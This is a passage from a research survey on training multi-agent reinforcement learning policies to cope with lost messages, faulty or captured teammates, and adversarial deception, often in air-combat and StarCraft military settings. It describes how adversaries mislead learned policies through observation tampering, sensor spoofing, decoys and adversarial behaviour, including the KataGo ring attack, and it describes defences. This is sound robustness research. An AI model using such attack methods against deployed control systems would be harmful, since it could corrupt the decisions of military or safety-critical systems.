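Blue lost more units with limited messages than with none, and Balasoiu and colleagues conclude that incomplete information can be worse than none. The evidence is weaker than Blue's losses suggest. Red's losses also rose, so part of the increase came from heavier fighting. One likely reason for the heavier fighting is that Blue's headquarters ordered every unit to converge on any enemy it learned of. Red's losses per Blue loss fell only from 1.00 to 0.91, and each figure is an average of ten runs.

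Sending enemy positions first reduced Blue's losses, but it reduced Red's by a similar proportion. Two sets of rules designed with military experts changed the priorities during combat, but they did no better than having no priorities.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to choose which message to send, in a scenario where Red's units stayed still. Blue's reward was the hit points Red lost minus those Blue lost. Blue scored −6.8 without messages, 0.8 when sending the oldest message first, 6.6 when sending the newest first, and 15.3 with the best learned policy. The units still moved and fought by fixed rules, so these preliminary results don't show how a learned tactical policy would cope without messages.

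### Robots that act at different times

Teammates' actions can also get out of sync. Most team algorithms assume that all agents choose their actions at the same moment and carry them out at once, but real robots take different amounts of time to reach a goal. If each robot waits for the slowest, the team loses time and may stop entirely if one goes offline.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Real-Time Multi-Robot Cooperative Exploration*, trained robots to explore unknown buildings, with each robot choosing a new goal as soon as it finishes the last one instead of waiting for its teammates. In the simpler of two simulators, the researchers made each robot pause for a random three to five steps between goals, so that the robots learned to work with teammates at different stages of their tasks. The robots exchange compact summaries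 of their surroundings, which cuts radio traffic by more than 90%. The policy accepts any number of teammates, so the others can continue if one drops out.

The policy transferred to two real wheeled robots. They explored the test area in 10% less time than robots trained synchronously, and in 34% less time than the fastest conventional planning method. The comparison does not separate the benefit of the random pauses from the benefit of not having to wait. Outdated information could also do little harm in this task, because a robot with an old position for its teammate might search the same room twice, which would only waste time.

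### Faulty and captured teammates

A faulty teammate can do more harm than a silent one, because the others keep cooperating with it. Computer scientists call a failure Byzantine when the failed part of a system keeps running and looks normal but may do anything.

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) models this as a game in which every agent has a type $\theta^i$ at the start of each episode, which is 0 if the agent is sound and 1 if an adversary controls it. The agents don't know each other's types, so each forms a belief about them from its history $H$ of observations and actions.

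Earlier methods looked for the policy that does best on average over all combinations of types, using their probabilities before the episode begins:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat{\pi}} V_{\theta}(s)\Big]$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the adversary's policy, and the minimum means the adversary does as much harm as it can. The new method replaces $p(\theta)$ with $p(\theta \mid H)$, the probabilities given what the agent has seen so far. An agent can then cooperate fully with teammates that have behaved well and rely less on one that has not. Li, Guo and colleagues prove that the new method does at least as well as the earlier one in the long run, because the agent's beliefs approach the truth. But a short engagement may end before an agent has seen enough to identify the faulty teammate.

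EIR-MAPPO extends MAPPO, a standard algorithm for training teams. The simulator records which agent is faulty, so a network can learn from examples to estimate whether each agent is faulty. An adversary trains alongside the team and learns faster, so the team always practises against something close to the worst case.

The researchers tested EIR-MAPPO on a simple matrix game, a food-gathering game with four agents and a StarCraft fight of four marines against three. In each test, an adversary took over one agent and learned the most harmful behaviour it could find against the finished policy. EIR-MAPPO scored close to the maximum possible under attack in all three games, about as well as a version that knew which agent was faulty. Without an attack, it did as well as ordinary MAPPO.

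In the StarCraft fight, a captured marine walked away from the battle and two teammates trained with another standard algorithm followed it, leaving one marine to face three enemies. Under the approach that used only the initial probabilities, two damaged marines retreated when the captured one advanced, apparently relying on it to help. Their retreat exposed a weaker ally. The EIR-MAPPO marines concentrated their fire and protected damaged teammates.

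EIR-MAPPO also did well when one agent's observations contained adversarial errors, although it had not trained on such errors. Across all the types of attack, it scored on average about 6% higher than the other methods in the first two games and 25% higher in StarCraft. Li, Guo and colleagues argue that errors in an agent's observations matter only because they change its actions, so they amount to another kind of faulty action.

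### Newer work on faulty teammates

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a later study with the same lead author. They ran 82,620 experiments on tasks that included quadrotor swarms and traffic control. Robustness to faulty actions did not carry over to faulty observations, and robustness to small errors in every agent did not carry over to a large error in a single agent. They name EIR-MAPPO as a method that resists faulty actions but remains vulnerable to faulty observations.

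The two claims are partly compatible. A misled agent may look like a faulty one to its teammates, so a policy that handles faulty teammates can limit the damage. But such a policy doesn't help the misled agent, and it offers little protection when every agent has bad information.

Li, Mao and colleagues also found that giving all agents the same network, a common way to speed up training, often reduced robustness. Choosing such settings better raised robustness by 35% on average without a new algorithm.

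EIR-MAPPO assumes a single faulty agent that stays faulty from start to finish. Newer methods relax both assumptions. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, train a team while a second learner chooses which agent fails and when, so practice concentrates on the moments when a failure matters most. They report better robustness in four test environments. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) allows for a hidden group of faulty agents that knows the team's plan before the group acts. However, its theory assumes one central policy for the whole team, which requires working links to every agent.

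*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents IBAL, a method that disrupts cooperation between agents during training. In each episode, IBAL splits the team at random into two groups and hides each group from the other. It also replaces some agents' actions with ones that have as little connection as possible to what the other group is doing.

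In a StarCraft fight with eight marines on each side, a team with standard training won 93% of undisturbed games but only 7% under this attack. The IBAL team won 99% of undisturbed games and 88% under attack. Teams trained against other kinds of attack won at most 16% under this one, so practice with one kind of disruption again gave little protection against another. IBAL had the advantage of training on this attack, but it also did fairly well against unfamiliar ones. Against Wolfpack, a coordinated attack on actions, it came first on two of six maps and second on the other four, behind the method trained for that attack.

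With one of three marines missing, the IBAL team won 25% of games and no other method won more than about 3%. Some of these losses were probably unavoidable with two marines facing three. Lee, Kang and colleagues did not compare IBAL with EIR-MAPPO, so their results don't show which is better.

### Doing without messages

Training a team to work without messages keeps lost messages from harming it. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes one such method, called tacit communication. The agents first learn to cooperate using explicit messages, and training then phases the messages out until the agents coordinate only through what they can observe. According to the survey, these agents perform about as well as agents that use messages, as long as their paths are not entirely independent of each other.

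In the example with targets X and Y, aircraft B could watch A turn towards Y and attack X instead. But B would need to have A in view and would have to wait until A's turn became visible. Tacit communication also can't convey facts that a teammate's movements don't reveal. On the StarCraft maps with a scout, the armed units could learn where the enemy was this way only if they could see the scout and its movements indicated the enemy's position.

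## False information supplied by an adversary

An enemy can mislead a team through a captured member. Without controlling any part of the team, it can also change data on the way to the policy, send false signals to the sensors, or behave in ways that lead the policy to make bad decisions from accurate data.

### Three routes of deception

Data tampering happens between the sensor and the policy. An intruder in a data link or an onboard computer could change any number that passes through it, including values that outside signals don't affect, such as the aircraft's remaining fuel. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of compromised battlefield sensors that transmit corrupted data. Tampering gives an enemy the most control over what the policy receives, but the enemy has to break into the system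 first, and operators may notice a large change.

Sensor deception includes spoofing signals, such as those from navigation satellites, and using decoys that return a radar echo like an aircraft's. The false signals still pass through detection, association and tracking, so the enemy has less control over the policy's observations. But the errors can be much larger, because a successful decoy adds a whole aircraft to them.

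An enemy can mislead a policy through its own manoeuvres, without access to the data or the sensors. In a feint, the traditional example, the sensors report the manoeuvre correctly but the policy responds badly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) treats misleading behaviour as a different problem from altered observations, because an opponent's actions change the true state and the observation changes with it. Encrypted links and better sensors therefore don't protect against misleading behaviour.

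According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), most research on attacking learned policies has altered their observations directly. Such experiments represent tampering well, but they represent sensor deception only where a false signal could change the policy's inputs in the same way.

### Random errors and chosen errors

A policy that copes with random errors may still fail when an enemy chooses errors of the same size. Suppose a policy adds up 100 equally weighted inputs to decide whether to turn left or right, and each input is wrong by one unit. If each error is equally likely to be positive or negative, most of them cancel and the total error is typically about 10. An enemy that gives every error the same sign makes the total error 100. With $n$ inputs, the enemy's total error is about $\sqrt{n}$ times the typical random one, or 256 times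 for an image of 256 by 256 pixels with one input per pixel. Neural networks often respond to small changes in roughly this way, although they are not simple sums and depend on some inputs more than others.

In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) found errors chosen by an adversary about ten times as effective as random noise. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of error on simulated robots. In Hopper, a policy scored 3,168 with exact observations and 2,915 with random errors, a loss of 8%. The strongest attack, with errors kept within the same limits, cut the score to 734, a loss of 77%. In Walker2d, a task with a two-legged robot, the losses were 3% and 80%, so testing with random errors alone would have made both policies look robust.

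An enemy can also choose when to supply false information. Suppose only one of an engagement's 96 decisions is critical. Random errors that spoil 1% of decisions will spoil the critical one in 1% of engagements. An enemy that recognises the critical decision can spoil it every time and leave the other 95 alone, with about the same overall error rate.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) found a similar gap when an adversary removed some of an agent's actions instead of falsifying its data. In a family of simplified poker games, targeted removal did 2.2 times as much harm as random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. The agents didn't recover with further training.

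### When the report may be a lie

In the north-or-south problem, a defender whose sensor was right 90% of the time did better to trust it than to pay for a scout. Suppose the enemy now reverses 30% of the sensor's reports at random. A report is right if it was correct and the enemy left it alone, or if it was wrong and the enemy reversed it:

$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$$

Guarding the reported side now scores 0.66, while scouting still scores 0.8 as long as the enemy can't deceive the scout. If the enemy reverses a share $r$ of the reports, guarding the reported side scores $0.9 - 0.8r$, so scouting is better when the enemy reverses more than one report in eight.

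Training with the sensor's real error rate of 10% would have taught the policy not to scout, which was correct for those conditions but wrong for a fight against a deceptive adversary.

The enemy does more harm if it knows which reports are correct. If it still reverses 30% of all reports but chooses only correct ones, the score falls to 0.6. But if it reversed every report, only 10% would be right, and a defender who noticed could guard the opposite side and score 0.9. If the enemy reverses half of all reports at random, the defender learns nothing from the reports.

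### The worst-case value of a policy

Zhang, Chen and colleagues put this kind of problem in a general form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds one element to the ordinary process, a set $B(s)$ for each state $s$, which contains the observations that an adversary can give the policy when the true state is $s$. The adversary picks an observation $\hat{s}$ from this set and the policy acts on it, but the environment responds according to the true state. The worst-case value of a policy $\pi$ is

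$$\tilde{V}^{\pi}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

In their experiments, $B(s)$ allows the adversary to change each number in the observation by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. Without a limit, the problem could become trivial because the adversary could report anything.

An ordinary partially observable process can't represent an adversary that supplies false information, because the adversary switches to a different set of errors when a designer retrains the policy to resist the first.

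In the north-or-south problem without the scout, guarding the reported side has a worst-case value of 0 if the adversary can always report either side. Always guarding north scores 1 when the attack comes from the north and 0 when it comes from the south. Choosing at random scores 0.5 in both cases. No fixed rule scores at least 0.5 in both, and no policy is best in both.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied state-adversarial Markov decision processes, in which an adversary alters what the policy observes. They proved that the best policy may need to randomize its actions, and that there may be no single policy that is best in every state. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a fixed rule that is best in every state. Their analysis covers policies that act only on the latest observation, and adversaries that always alter the observation of a given state in the same way. A policy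 with memory might notice that successive reports were inconsistent.

### A deceived commander in StarCraft II

Dabholkar and colleagues, from Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory, tested the effect of data tampering on a tactical policy. The policy commands five groups of ground and air units in a version of StarCraft II modified to resemble real forces. It orders each group to do nothing or to move to one of nine areas, attacking any enemy within range on the way. It receives a map image of 256 by 256 pixels, which includes both sides' positions, and 287 other numbers, such as the health of each unit.

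In TigerClaw, a scenario developed by US Army experts, the policy's Blue force attacks across a dry riverbed with only two viable crossing points. In NTC, named after the Army's National Training Center, Blue defends Fort Irwin. Blue gains 10 points for each Red unit it destroys and loses 10 for each of its own units destroyed. TigerClaw also awards 10 points for each Blue unit that crosses the riverbed and deducts 10 for a retreat. Red follows a fixed script. The researchers trained agents on uncorrupted data with the standard algorithms PPO and A3C, then ran 100 episodes for each setting.

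The simulated attacker could read and alter every observation. It also had full access to the policy's network, so it could calculate which small changes would do most to turn the policy away from its preferred action. In most cases, the median reward fell steeply with a perturbation budget of only 0.05 or 0.08. Further increases in the budget had progressively smaller effects. Attacks with small budgets were less reliable, with rewards that varied widely from one episode to the next.

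At a budget of 0.1, which the researchers considered the best compromise between damage and concealment, the PPO agent in TigerClaw often sent its units to areas with no enemy. Some units moved back and forth around one spot. The aviation units, which are critical to winning this scenario, strayed off course and finished with 2% of their health, while Red's aviation finished with 77%.

In NTC, the attack made Blue retreat from the advancing Red force instead of pursuing it. Blue's casualties rose only slightly because the two sides fought less, so a test that counted only those casualties would have missed most of the failure.

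The map image was the main weakness. In three of the four combinations of scenario and algorithm, small changes to the image alone did about as much harm as changes to all the data, while changes to the 287 numbers alone did little. The image shows the terrain and the positions of the troops, and its 65,536 pixels give an attacker far more values in which to hide small errors.

### Why poorly trained agents were more stable

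The exception was the A3C agent in TigerClaw, which the attack barely affected. Even without an attack, this agent earned a much lower reward than the PPO agent. To check whether the algorithm explained its stability, Dabholkar and colleagues trained another PPO agent for only 1 million steps instead of about 40 million, until its reward was similar to the A3C agent's. This PPO agent was similarly stable under attack.

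The researchers then sampled 10,000 slightly altered versions of a single observation and measured how far each agent's output moved from its original choice. This measure, the loss, was very often close to zero for both weak agents. The researchers describe a region where the loss is near zero as flat, and suggest that small changes to the observation there are not enough to change an agent's action.

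An agent that gives the same order whatever it observes can't be misled, but this stability has little tactical value because the agent can't respond to the enemy. Such stability also distorts relative reward, the reward under attack divided by the reward without one, which the study uses to compare algorithms. If an attack takes a good agent from 100 points to 60 and a poor one from 40 to 38, the poor agent has a relative reward of 0.95 and the good one only 0.6, even though the good agent is still the better choice under attack.

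The weak agents may also have been less robust than they looked. The attack uses the slope of the loss to choose its changes, so it has little to guide it where the loss is flat. The researchers chose this method over more powerful ones because it needs less computation. A weak attack can make a policy look robust. In Walker2d, an attack from earlier research reduced the reward only from 4,620 to 4,589, while the strongest attack by Zhang, Chen and colleagues reduced it to 914.

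The StarCraft study's main limit is that a real enemy would seldom know the network. Keeping the network secret may not fully protect it, though, because *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) found that changes designed to disrupt one policy also interfered with others trained for the same task. An enemy might therefore develop an attack using its own policy, but it would still have to insert the changes into the data during the battle. The StarCraft study also didn't test random errors of the same size, so it can't show how much of the damage came from the way the errors were chosen.

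### Opponents that win without falsifying anything

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed that an opponent can defeat a learned policy through behaviour alone. The victims were policies for simulated robot contests, trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps. Each adversary trained against its victim for 20 million steps. It could play the victim without limit, but had no access to the victim's network and couldn't directly change its inputs.

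In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker. The adversary, playing the blocker, learned to collapse on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, yet the runner usually fell over without being touched. The researchers then repeated the contest with a runner that could not see its opponent, by fixing the opponent's position in the runner's observations at a typical starting value.

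| Runner | Games won by normal blocker | Games won by adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Does not see its opponent | 78% | About 1% |

Seeing the opponent helped the runner against the normal blocker, but accurate information about the adversary's position caused nearly all of the runner's defeats by the adversary. Extra information doesn't hurt an agent that uses it well, so the runner had evidently learned a poor response to some positions. The runner had also not trained against opponents that moved at random or lay still, yet they won less than 1% of these games, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the failure.

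The method was not always so successful. In a sumo contest where falling over meant losing, the adversary knelt in a stable position instead. It beat one victim in 88% of games but did worse than normal opponents against two others. It was also much less effective with four-legged robots, where it controlled 15 of the numbers in the victim's observation instead of 24. This fits the pattern that controlling more of the victim's inputs gives an adversary more opportunities, although the robots differed in other ways too.

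These victims played below human level, so a stronger policy might have resisted. Wang and colleagues tested this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go both players see the whole board, so the observation equals the state. KataGo also checks its choices by searching possible continuations before each move. When it searches 4,096 positions per move, it plays well above the level of the best human players.

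The adversary beat KataGo at that setting in 97.3% of 1,000 games, though it lost to human amateurs. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. The adversary won by leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically over 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

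More search helped KataGo but did not solve the problem. When it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it had never trained against either program.

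KataGo was skilled and had accurate information, but it was still vulnerable in positions that its training had rarely covered. An air combat policy trained only against copies of itself could have the same weakness. However, an enemy would need a way to find it, such as access to the policy, a close substitute for it, or records of many engagements. Physical limits on aircraft might also rule out some of the strange behaviour that works in a game.

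### Training under attack

Adversarial training exposes a policy to attacks so that it learns to resist them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that doing this directly often made learning unstable. They proposed smoothing the policy's response by penalising it during training whenever a permitted change in its observation would cause a large change in its action. The table compares ordinary training, training with attacks during half of the training steps, and training with this penalty.

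| Task and training | Exact observations | Random errors | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Hopper, attacked in training | 174 | 141 | 42 |
| Hopper, smoothed | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d, ordinary | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Walker2d, attacked in training | −11 | −11 | −12 |
| Walker2d, smoothed | 4,912 | 4,895 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid, ordinary | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
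| Humanoid, attacked in training | 234 | 240 | 98 |
| Humanoid, smoothed | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

Training the policies directly under attack ruined their performance even when their observations were exact. Smoothing improved every score, but the smoothed Hopper policy still lost 60% of its reward under the strongest attack. Each row in the table describes only one agent, but when the researchers repeated ordinary and smoothed training at least 15 times per task, most smoothed agents still resisted attack better than ordinary ones.

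The penalty has a theoretical basis. Let $D$ be the largest change in the probabilities of the policy's actions that any permitted false observation can cause. The reward lost to the worst attack is then at most $\alpha D$, where

$$\alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] R_{\max}$$

and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$. But the total discounted reward can vary by at most 200 times $R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only when $D$ is below about 1%. It gives a good reason to make policies smoother, but it will rarely guarantee a useful score.

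A more practical guarantee applies to single actions. Software can pass the full range of observations allowed by the attack budget through the network at once and calculate outer bounds on the network's outputs. If the preferred action is the same everywhere within those bounds, no attack within the budget can change it, and the action is certified.

An agent can withstand an attack even when its actions can't be certified. In the Atari game Pong, one smoothed agent kept its perfect score of 21 under attack even though none of its actions could be certified. An ordinary agent's score fell from 21 to −21, the lowest possible. A certificate guarantees only that errors within the budget won't change the action, which may have been wrong to begin with. A decoy that adds an aircraft would normally fall outside that budget.

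Protection can reduce performance when there is no attack, by amounts that vary widely. In the Atari game BankHeist, smoothing lowered the score without an attack from 1,308 to 1,245 and raised the score under attack from 56 to 1,006. An earlier method, which adapted certified defences from image recognition, scored 239 without an attack, less than a fifth of the ordinary agent's score, and 191 under a weaker attack.

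In a task where three simulated vehicles collect data from ground sensors, smoothing the policy slowed it slightly when there were no errors and helped slightly when there were. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average completion time of 18.08 units for an ordinary policy and 18.15 for a smoothed one. At the higher error level, random errors raised these averages to 18.68 and 18.33, and errors chosen by an adversary raised them to 19.76 and 18.84. Times varied considerably between runs. The adversary tried to change the vehicles' actions as much as possible rather than to delay them, so a better adversary might have done more harm.

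Smoothing could reduce performance more in combat, where a small difference in the situation sometimes calls for a completely different action, as when an interceptor has to choose between full left and full right. A policy whose actions changed only gradually would be harder to manipulate, but it would also make a weak turn when it needed a full one.

### Repeated attempts to defend Go programs

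A policy trained against one misleading adversary can still lose to another that behaves differently. Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against the adversary that had beaten it, which cut that adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. However, the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents mostly prevented this, but the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. New adversaries beat both retrained runners at least as often as before. They won by tripping the runner instead of confusing it, so retraining may at least have removed the easier way to win.

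Go should be easier to defend, because the programs are far stronger than people, the rules limit what an attacker can do, and human players can easily learn to avoid the ring attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had begun starting a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from positions typical of the attack. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary searched for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. For the third, they built a Go program on a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the type KataGo originally used.

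| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Positions searched per move by defender |
|---|---|---|
| Selected positions, December 2023 network | 91% | 512 |
| Selected positions, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds, final adversary of the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

Every defence failed against a newly trained adversary. The adversary that won 81% of games used less than 5% as much computing power as the program it defeated. Most of the new attacks varied the ring in ways that human players find unimportant. The exception was the 91% result, in which the adversary exploited a rule against repeating earlier positions.

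The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo lost a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had trained against. The adversary that won 81% of games won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Training against known attacks took relatively little computing power, but finding new ones took 18 times as much, which limited how many KataGo could practise against.

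In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work, KataGo's developer explains that rings can combine with the stones around them in an enormous number of ways. They are rare in self-play, and what the program learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over well enough. An adversary needs to find only one combination that the program misjudges. KataGo's main training run switched to transformers in August 2026, according to its update log. The new networks are stronger, but after the earlier transformer's defeats, there is little reason to expect the change alone to remove the weakness.

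More varied opponents may help more. *DiffFP* (2025) describes methods that keep a pool of strategies and repeatedly train new ones to beat it, which exposes weaknesses during training. Each new strategy takes time to train, and with a limited budget the pool fills up with half-trained opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested ordinary competitive training in a simpler setting, the fighting game Street Fighter. Policies trained against opponents were mostly harder to exploit than one trained alone, but a dedicated adversary eventually beat the best policy from every method more than half the time.

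Adversarial training for teams has an additional problem, because an adversary that shares the team's reward and tries to lower it can do so most easily by playing badly itself, which teaches its partner very little. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a method that prevents this self-sabotage. Policies trained this way coped better with unfamiliar partners, and the method's adversaries found real weaknesses in policies trained by other methods.

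## Training methods that prepare a policy for poor information

Adversarial training prepares a policy for errors that an enemy chooses, while other training methods mostly deal with accidental faults such as noise, gaps and delay. Designers can add these faults to the simulator, give the policy a memory, use true state data only during training, or correct the simulator with measurements from real sensors. Most successful systems combine several of these methods.

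### Domain randomisation

In domain randomisation, the designer picks a range for each uncertain property of the simulator, and the simulator draws new values for every engagement. For information faults, those properties include the size of the sensor noise, the share of readings that go missing, the length of the gaps and the delay. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average value over the whole range:

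$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[V^{\pi}_{\xi}\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is one setting of the simulator and $p$ is the distribution the designer chose. The method assumes that real conditions fall within the range $p$ covers.

The range of sensor accuracies used in training changes what the policy learns. In the north-or-south problem, scouting scores 0.8, and guarding the side the sensor reports earns a score equal to the sensor's accuracy. Suppose the designer draws that accuracy evenly from a range and doesn't tell the policy the value.

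| Sensor accuracy in training | What the policy learns | Score if real accuracy is 0.6 | Score if real accuracy is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | Trust the sensor | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Always scout | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 to 1.0, with a way to find out the accuracy | Scout if accuracy is below 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.95 |

With the wide range, the average accuracy is 0.75, so the policy always scouts, even when its sensor is right 95% of the time. This caution is correct when the policy doesn't know how good its sensor is, but it wastes a good sensor. The policy in the third row avoids this waste because it can find out the accuracy, for example by comparing earlier reports with what happened next.

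A wide range can also stop the policy from learning at all. Da and colleagues report that heavy randomisation can make training unstable, and that a common solution is to start with easy conditions and widen the range as the policy improves. Automatic Domain Randomization does this without the designer having to tune the ranges by hand. The drone interceptor's ten training stages followed the same idea but were designed by hand.

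Drone racing provides some evidence of the trade-off between speed and caution. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone from Delft University of Technology and the control networks trained for it. The most reliable network trained with nearly all of the drone's physical properties varying by about 50%. It succeeded in 38 of 43 flights, with a best time of about 23 seconds. The fastest network trained with some properties varying by only 15% or 20%, and finished in 16.56 seconds. However, the networks also trained with different rewards and gate sizes, so randomising the properties may explain only part of the difference.

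Results from the same drone show that randomising one thing doesn't prepare a policy for errors in another. The team varied drag, motor strength and similar properties, but the control network was still designed to receive a perfect estimate of the drone's position. The simulator predicted real completion times well but crashes poorly, because it didn't accurately model errors in the camera-based position estimates, and those errors caused some of the real crashes.

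### Memory

A policy with memory can average out noise, bridge gaps and work out how reliable its sensors are. Besides a stack of recent observations, designers can use a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers $m$ from step to step and learns how to update them:

$$m_t = f(m_{t-1},\, o_t,\, a_{t-1})$$

A stack of recent observations contains nothing older than its window, and the time that window covers depends on how often the agent acts. Eight observations span 70 seconds in BVR Gym's one-on-one scenario but only 0.14 seconds at the AlphaDogfight rate of 50 actions a second. A recurrent network has no fixed window, but it has to learn what information to keep.

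A short memory is enough for some problems. Hu and colleagues show this for stable linear systems, where the present estimate depends on the estimate from $l$ steps ago as follows:

$$\hat{x}_t = M^{l}\,\hat{x}_{t-l} + \text{terms from the last } l \text{ observations and actions}$$

The matrix $M$ combines the system's dynamics with the filter's corrections. Under the paper's assumptions, $M^{l}$ shrinks exponentially as $l$ grows, so old information soon has little influence. If that influence falls by 10% at each step, about 0.5% remains after 50 steps. The memory the policy needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

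Some tactical information stays useful for a long time. A missile site that fired once and then fell silent may still be there ten minutes later, but a policy that receives only a short stack of recent observations will have no record of it. A recurrent network could retain that information, but only if its training included engagements where doing so improved the result. The pendulum controller, for example, learned to ignore its action history because its first simulator had no delay, so the history did not help.

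### A critic that sees the true state

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained the policy for their racing drone, Swift, on estimates of the drone's position, orientation and velocity. The critic used in training received the exact values as privileged information.

The policy improves by following the gradient

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(a \mid o)\, A(s,a)\big]$$

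where $A(s,a)$, the advantage, is how much better action $a$ is than the critic's estimate for state $s$. The true state affects the size of each update, but the policy's only input is the observation $o$.

This is why giving the critic full information doesn't teach the policy the same bad habits as giving the policy full information. In the north-or-south problem, a defender that has no sensor and is still learning might guard north, guard south or scout with equal probability. The critic is given the attacker's side and predicts an average score of $(1 + 0 + 0.8)/3 = 0.6$. Guarding north has an advantage of +0.4 when the attack comes from the north and −0.6 when it comes from the south, which averages −0.1. Guarding south has the same average. Scouting has an advantage of +0.2 in both cases, so the defender learns to scout.

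The defender in the example gets the same observation in both cases, so the swings between +0.4 and −0.6 are effectively noise, and it needs many engagements to average them out. The critic can't help if the defender never tries scouting, or if the simulator leaves out the faults that the policy will meet in use.

### Copying a teacher

A student policy that copies a teacher with perfect information gets a correct answer at every step instead of a reward at the end. The WallCrossing results suggest that it can therefore learn much faster than by trial and error.

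Training a student to imitate a teacher that has perfect information relies on the student's history containing whatever the teacher's choice depends on. If the teacher turns towards a target's exact position, a student with several noisy readings of that position can estimate it and turn almost the same way. But if the teacher turns away from an aircraft that the student can't detect, the student can't learn when to turn, which creates an imitation gap.

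Swift's designers first trained a policy on exact data, then continued to train the same policy, by reward, on realistic estimates. They did not train the final policy to copy one that had full information. Further training by reward can correct a habit that works only with exact data, provided the policy tries something better during that training.

### Rehearsal in MicroRTS

Reinforcement learning as a rehearsal adds an incentive to seek information. Banerjee (2023) developed the method for the US Air Force Research Laboratory in *Reinforcement Learning as a Rehearsal for Planning in Air Battle Management (RLAR)*. The project originally aimed at a wargame called Stratagem but used MicroRTS, a small strategy game. Each MicroRTS player gathers resources, builds soldiers and tries to destroy everything the opponent owns, but sees only what is near its own units.

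An earlier version of rehearsal learned the value of each action given both the true state $s$ and the agent's observation $o$, along with the probability of each state given the observation. After training, it combined the two:

$$\pi(o) = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s} P(s \mid o)\, Q(s, o, a)$$

The formula resembles QMDP's average over a belief. For MicroRTS, Banerjee replaced it with a policy that acts on the agent's own observations and a critic that also receives the opponent's observations and actions.

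A third network predicts what the opponent can see, using only the agent's own history. The policy has an incentive to make this prediction more certain, for example by stationing a unit near the enemy base, where the unit sees much of what the enemy sees.

Banerjee compared three versions after 5,500 training games each against MicroPhantom, the runner-up in recent MicroRTS competitions. All three started from a policy that imitated recorded games between MicroPhantom and the champion, MentalSeal. A win earned 1,000 points, a loss −1,000, and a draw 50 plus the final game score.

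| Map | Ordinary critic | Critic with opponent's data | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| basesWorkers | −999 | −516 | −250 |
| complexBasesWorkers | 592 | 944 | 978 |
| FourBasesWorkers | 255 | 917 | 949 |
| LetMeOut | 126 | 933 | 980 |

On the last three maps, more than 90% of the improvement came from the critic's access to the opponent's data. The prediction network helped more on the first map, but results there varied widely and the agent still lost more often than it won. Rehearsal led the agent to approach the enemy base sooner and more consistently as training progressed, but early scouting didn't always lead to a win. Banerjee suggests that a simple reward for seeing more enemy units might speed up learning as much.

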